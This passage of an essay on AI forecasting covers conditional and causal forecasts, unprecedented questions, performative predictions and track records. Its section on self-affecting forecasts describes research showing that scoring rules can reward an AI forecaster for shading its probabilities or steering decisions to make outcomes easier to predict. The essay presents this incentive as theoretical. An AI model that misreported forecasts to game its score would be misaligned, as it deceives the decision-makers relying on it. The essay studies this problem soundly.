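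None of this applies to the smallest probabilities. Tetlock's forecasters could answer 0 or 10% but nothing in between, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the study can't show whether a forecaster thought a risk was one in 50 or one in a million.

### Conditional and causal questions

Decision-makers rarely want just a single probability. De Neufville argues that they need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less likely. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the probability of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election.

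*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's work on conditional questions. The AI systems that did badly on these questions in the institute's test about a year earlier apparently didn't fully understand what a condition was. The researchers expected gradual improvement, not a sudden leap once a model grasped the idea. They thought the best systems were still worse at this than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess how they compared with an ordinary smart person. A new test was due within months. A system's 2025 record on ordinary questions would therefore have been a poor guide to its conditional forecasts, and nobody has yet shown that this has changed.

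Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the question that a decision-maker has in mind. "What will happen if A happens?" differs from "what will happen if we bring A about?", because A may be a symptom of something else. Alexander gives the example of a party choosing between a socialist candidate and a moderate one. The party might be more likely to nominate the socialist during an economic crisis, which would also help whichever candidate it chose. With some invented numbers:

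| | Crisis (30% chance) | No crisis (70% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Party nominates the socialist | 80% | 10% |
| Socialist wins if nominated | 85% | 35% |
| Moderate wins if nominated | 90% | 45% |

The moderate is the stronger candidate whether or not there is a crisis. But if we learn only that the party has nominated the socialist, a crisis becomes much more likely, and the party's chance of winning is 74%, compared with 49% if we learn only that it has nominated the moderate. Both forecasts are correct, yet a party that used them to choose its candidate would choose the wrong one. If it commits now, before anyone knows whether there will be a crisis, its chance of winning is 50% with the socialist and 58.5% with the moderate.

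The researchers suggested that an AI could turn conditional forecasts into causal ones by holding other factors fixed. In the example, it would compare the candidates within a crisis and outside one, then average the results. Ten such yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but not for a machine. The method works only if the system includes the factors that matter. If it leaves out the crisis, its forecasts will still favor the socialist. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

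Companies already sell these forecasts. According to FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, its system forecasts both branches together to keep them consistent. This consistency is useful, but both forecasts could still be wrong. The company also added explicitly causal forecasts after seeing a draft of one of Alexander's posts.

Conditional forecasts are hard to check because a question settles only if its condition comes true. If that happens one time in five, 2,000 questions produce 400 outcomes. Questions about policies that no government adopts never settle, and these may be the policies a reformer most wants to know about. Causal forecasts are even harder to score, because we can observe only the outcome of the choice that was made. Randomised trials partly solve this problem, since a system could forecast their results before publication, but governments are unlikely to randomise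 decisions about wars or treaties.

Simulated worlds avoid the problem. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasters on Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and fight. The forecaster gets a report on the state of a game and answers questions about its future, and then the game continues. Researchers can load the same saved game twice, change one thing in one copy, and compare the results. They can also choose any forecast horizon and generate plenty of rare disasters. Real politics doesn't follow a game's fixed rules, so a high score wouldn't prove that a system understands sanctions. But if a system forecasts ordinary events in Freeciv well and the effects of interventions badly, its users should worry that the same gap exists outside the game.

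### Unprecedented change

Alexander refused to defer to the AI forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for a US–China treaty to slow down AI because he thought the question was too unusual for the systems. As support, he argues in Astral Codex Ten that AI experts, including many people in his own movement, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters.

The 2022 tournament gives him some support. Its participants forecast how well AI would do on three standard tests and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on these four questions, and experts gave 24.6%. For the gold medal, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The four results would shift the odds in the experts' favour by a factor of about 65 if they were independent,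 but only about 2.5 if they all reflected one surprise, that AI improved faster than almost anyone expected. The second assumption seems nearer the truth, since the same advances in language models lie behind all four results.

Later forecasts have gone wrong in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, within the year, and it counts this among their failures. Some specialists think the mistakes are correlated and amount to a single piece of bad luck, while others suspect the forecasting method. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which may work badly when nothing similar has happened. Telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress apparently doesn't help,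 because the forecaster then raises its probabilities for everything related to AI without working out the consequences.

But the experts' advantage was in forecasting what AI would be able to do. Whether two rival governments will sign a treaty is much closer to an ordinary geopolitical question. Nor can we tell from the underestimates of AI progress whether the treaty forecasts are too high or too low, since faster progress might frighten the two countries into an agreement or make each less willing to stop. Experts also had no overall lead in the tournament, and both groups were too optimistic about clean technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

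Alexander admits that his refusal is "a bad look", because he warns in the same post that other people will stubbornly ignore AI forecasts. Almost every important question is unusual in some way, so a user could easily dismiss any unwelcome forecast as outside the system's range. A user who makes this objection should have to say in advance which questions it covers.

Someone who doubts a forecast can also still give it weight. If she thinks there's an 80% chance that the systems are about right at 2%, and a 20% chance that they have no insight and she should use her own guess of 20%, her combined forecast is 5.6%. That is nearly three times the systems' 2%, but a treaty still looks unlikely. A donor can accept the systems' forecasts and still have reason to fund the treaty campaign. Her decision depends on how much the campaign would raise the chance of a treaty, a causal effect that a single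 probability for the treaty doesn't measure. An increase from 1% to 2% might well be worth the money.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

So far we have assumed that forecasts don't affect the events they predict, but those of a widely trusted AI forecaster may. Suppose a newspaper publishes its estimate of the chance that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank. If the estimate is below 30%, customers stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. Otherwise, they panic and the chance is 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would therefore both be correct. A system that always forecast 5% for such banks would be perfectly calibrated, as would one that always forecast 90%, but the second system would ruin most of the banks.

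An accuracy score can even reward the more harmful forecast. In this example, the expected Brier score is 0.0475 for a forecast of 5% and 0.09 for a forecast of 90%, so the system scores better by keeping customers calm. But if panic made a run 99% likely, a forecast of 99% would have an expected score of about 0.01, and the system would get its best score by causing the run.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a smoother version of the example, in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all confirm themselves. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast can't affect the event. When it can, they prove that every strictly proper rule will in some cases give a dishonest forecast a better score than the only honest one.

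Suppose the chance of a bank run is 20% plus half of whatever the system forecasts. The only honest forecast is 40%, because 20% plus half of 40% is 40%. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the system forecasts 0% instead, the chance of a run falls to 20% and the expected score is 0.20. This forecast is 20 percentage points too low, but it scores better because it made the outcome easier to predict. Chan (2022) likewise found in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scores can encourage experts to manipulate events through their forecasts.

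Oesterheld and colleagues offer a partial remedy for yes-or-no questions. If there is a known limit on how strongly a forecast can affect the event, they can design a score that keeps the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like. But the rewards then differ enormously across the probability scale, so a system trained this way might forecast well near 67% and poorly near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. In their simplified simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 points were common. A more promising approach is to change the training so that the system adjusts its forecast to match the world's response but is never rewarded for changing that response.

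Some forecasts prompt actions that make them wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low. If the government acts on any forecast above 50%, and cases rise if and only if it doesn't act, then no probability is correct. The solution is to forecast cases with distancing and cases without it, since neither answer depends on what the forecaster says. An honest forecast is then possible, but ordinary proper scoring rules still don't guarantee one. The forecaster is scored only on the option the government picks, so it can improve its score by steering the government away from an option whose results are hard to predict.

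The evidence about deliberate misreporting is theoretical. These papers prove that the incentive can exist and explore it in simulations, but they don't show a real AI forecaster acting on it. Also, a system trained on questions that had already been resolved can't have influenced the outcomes it learned from.

### What to ask for before relying on a probability

A user should first ask for the system's record on similar questions, sorted by type and horizon. The foreign ministry would want to know how many forecasts the system has made about wars, how far ahead it made them, how many of the wars happened, and how its score compares with the score from always forecasting the base rate. If the longest forecast in the record covers six months, the ministry should treat a ten-year forecast as an extrapolation. Conditional forecasts need a separate record, including the number of conditions that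 came true.

The developer should also say which questions the record covers and who chose them. The description should be specific enough for an outsider to check, such as "every question on this platform about armed conflict that opened in 2026". With a vague description like "a selection of geopolitical questions", readers can't tell whether the developer selected the ones that went well. The description should also include questions that the platform cancelled and those that are still open. Otherwise a system that predicts quick disasters could look too pessimistic or too optimistic because of which questions have settled so far.

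Forecasts need to be publicly dated before the outcome. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026) asked ChatGPT for real-time forecasts of American inflation and found them largely inaccurate and out of date. When they had it simulate forecasts for past dates, the results were comparable to existing benchmarks. A developer who published only the simulated forecasts would have appeared to have a better record. Where a forecast might influence the event, the developer can leave a sealed copy with someone independent until afterwards. This keeps the test fair, but it doesn't help with forecasts that people are going to act on.

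For many important questions, no relevant record will exist. The user can then work out which probabilities would change the decision. If the ministry would evacuate its staff at any risk above 1%, it would evacuate on the system's forecast of 5%, and would do the same if the forecast should have been 3% or 10%. If it would evacuate only above 6%, the decision depends on a degree of calibration that nobody has demonstrated for that kind of question, and the ministry should look for other evidence before relying on the forecast.
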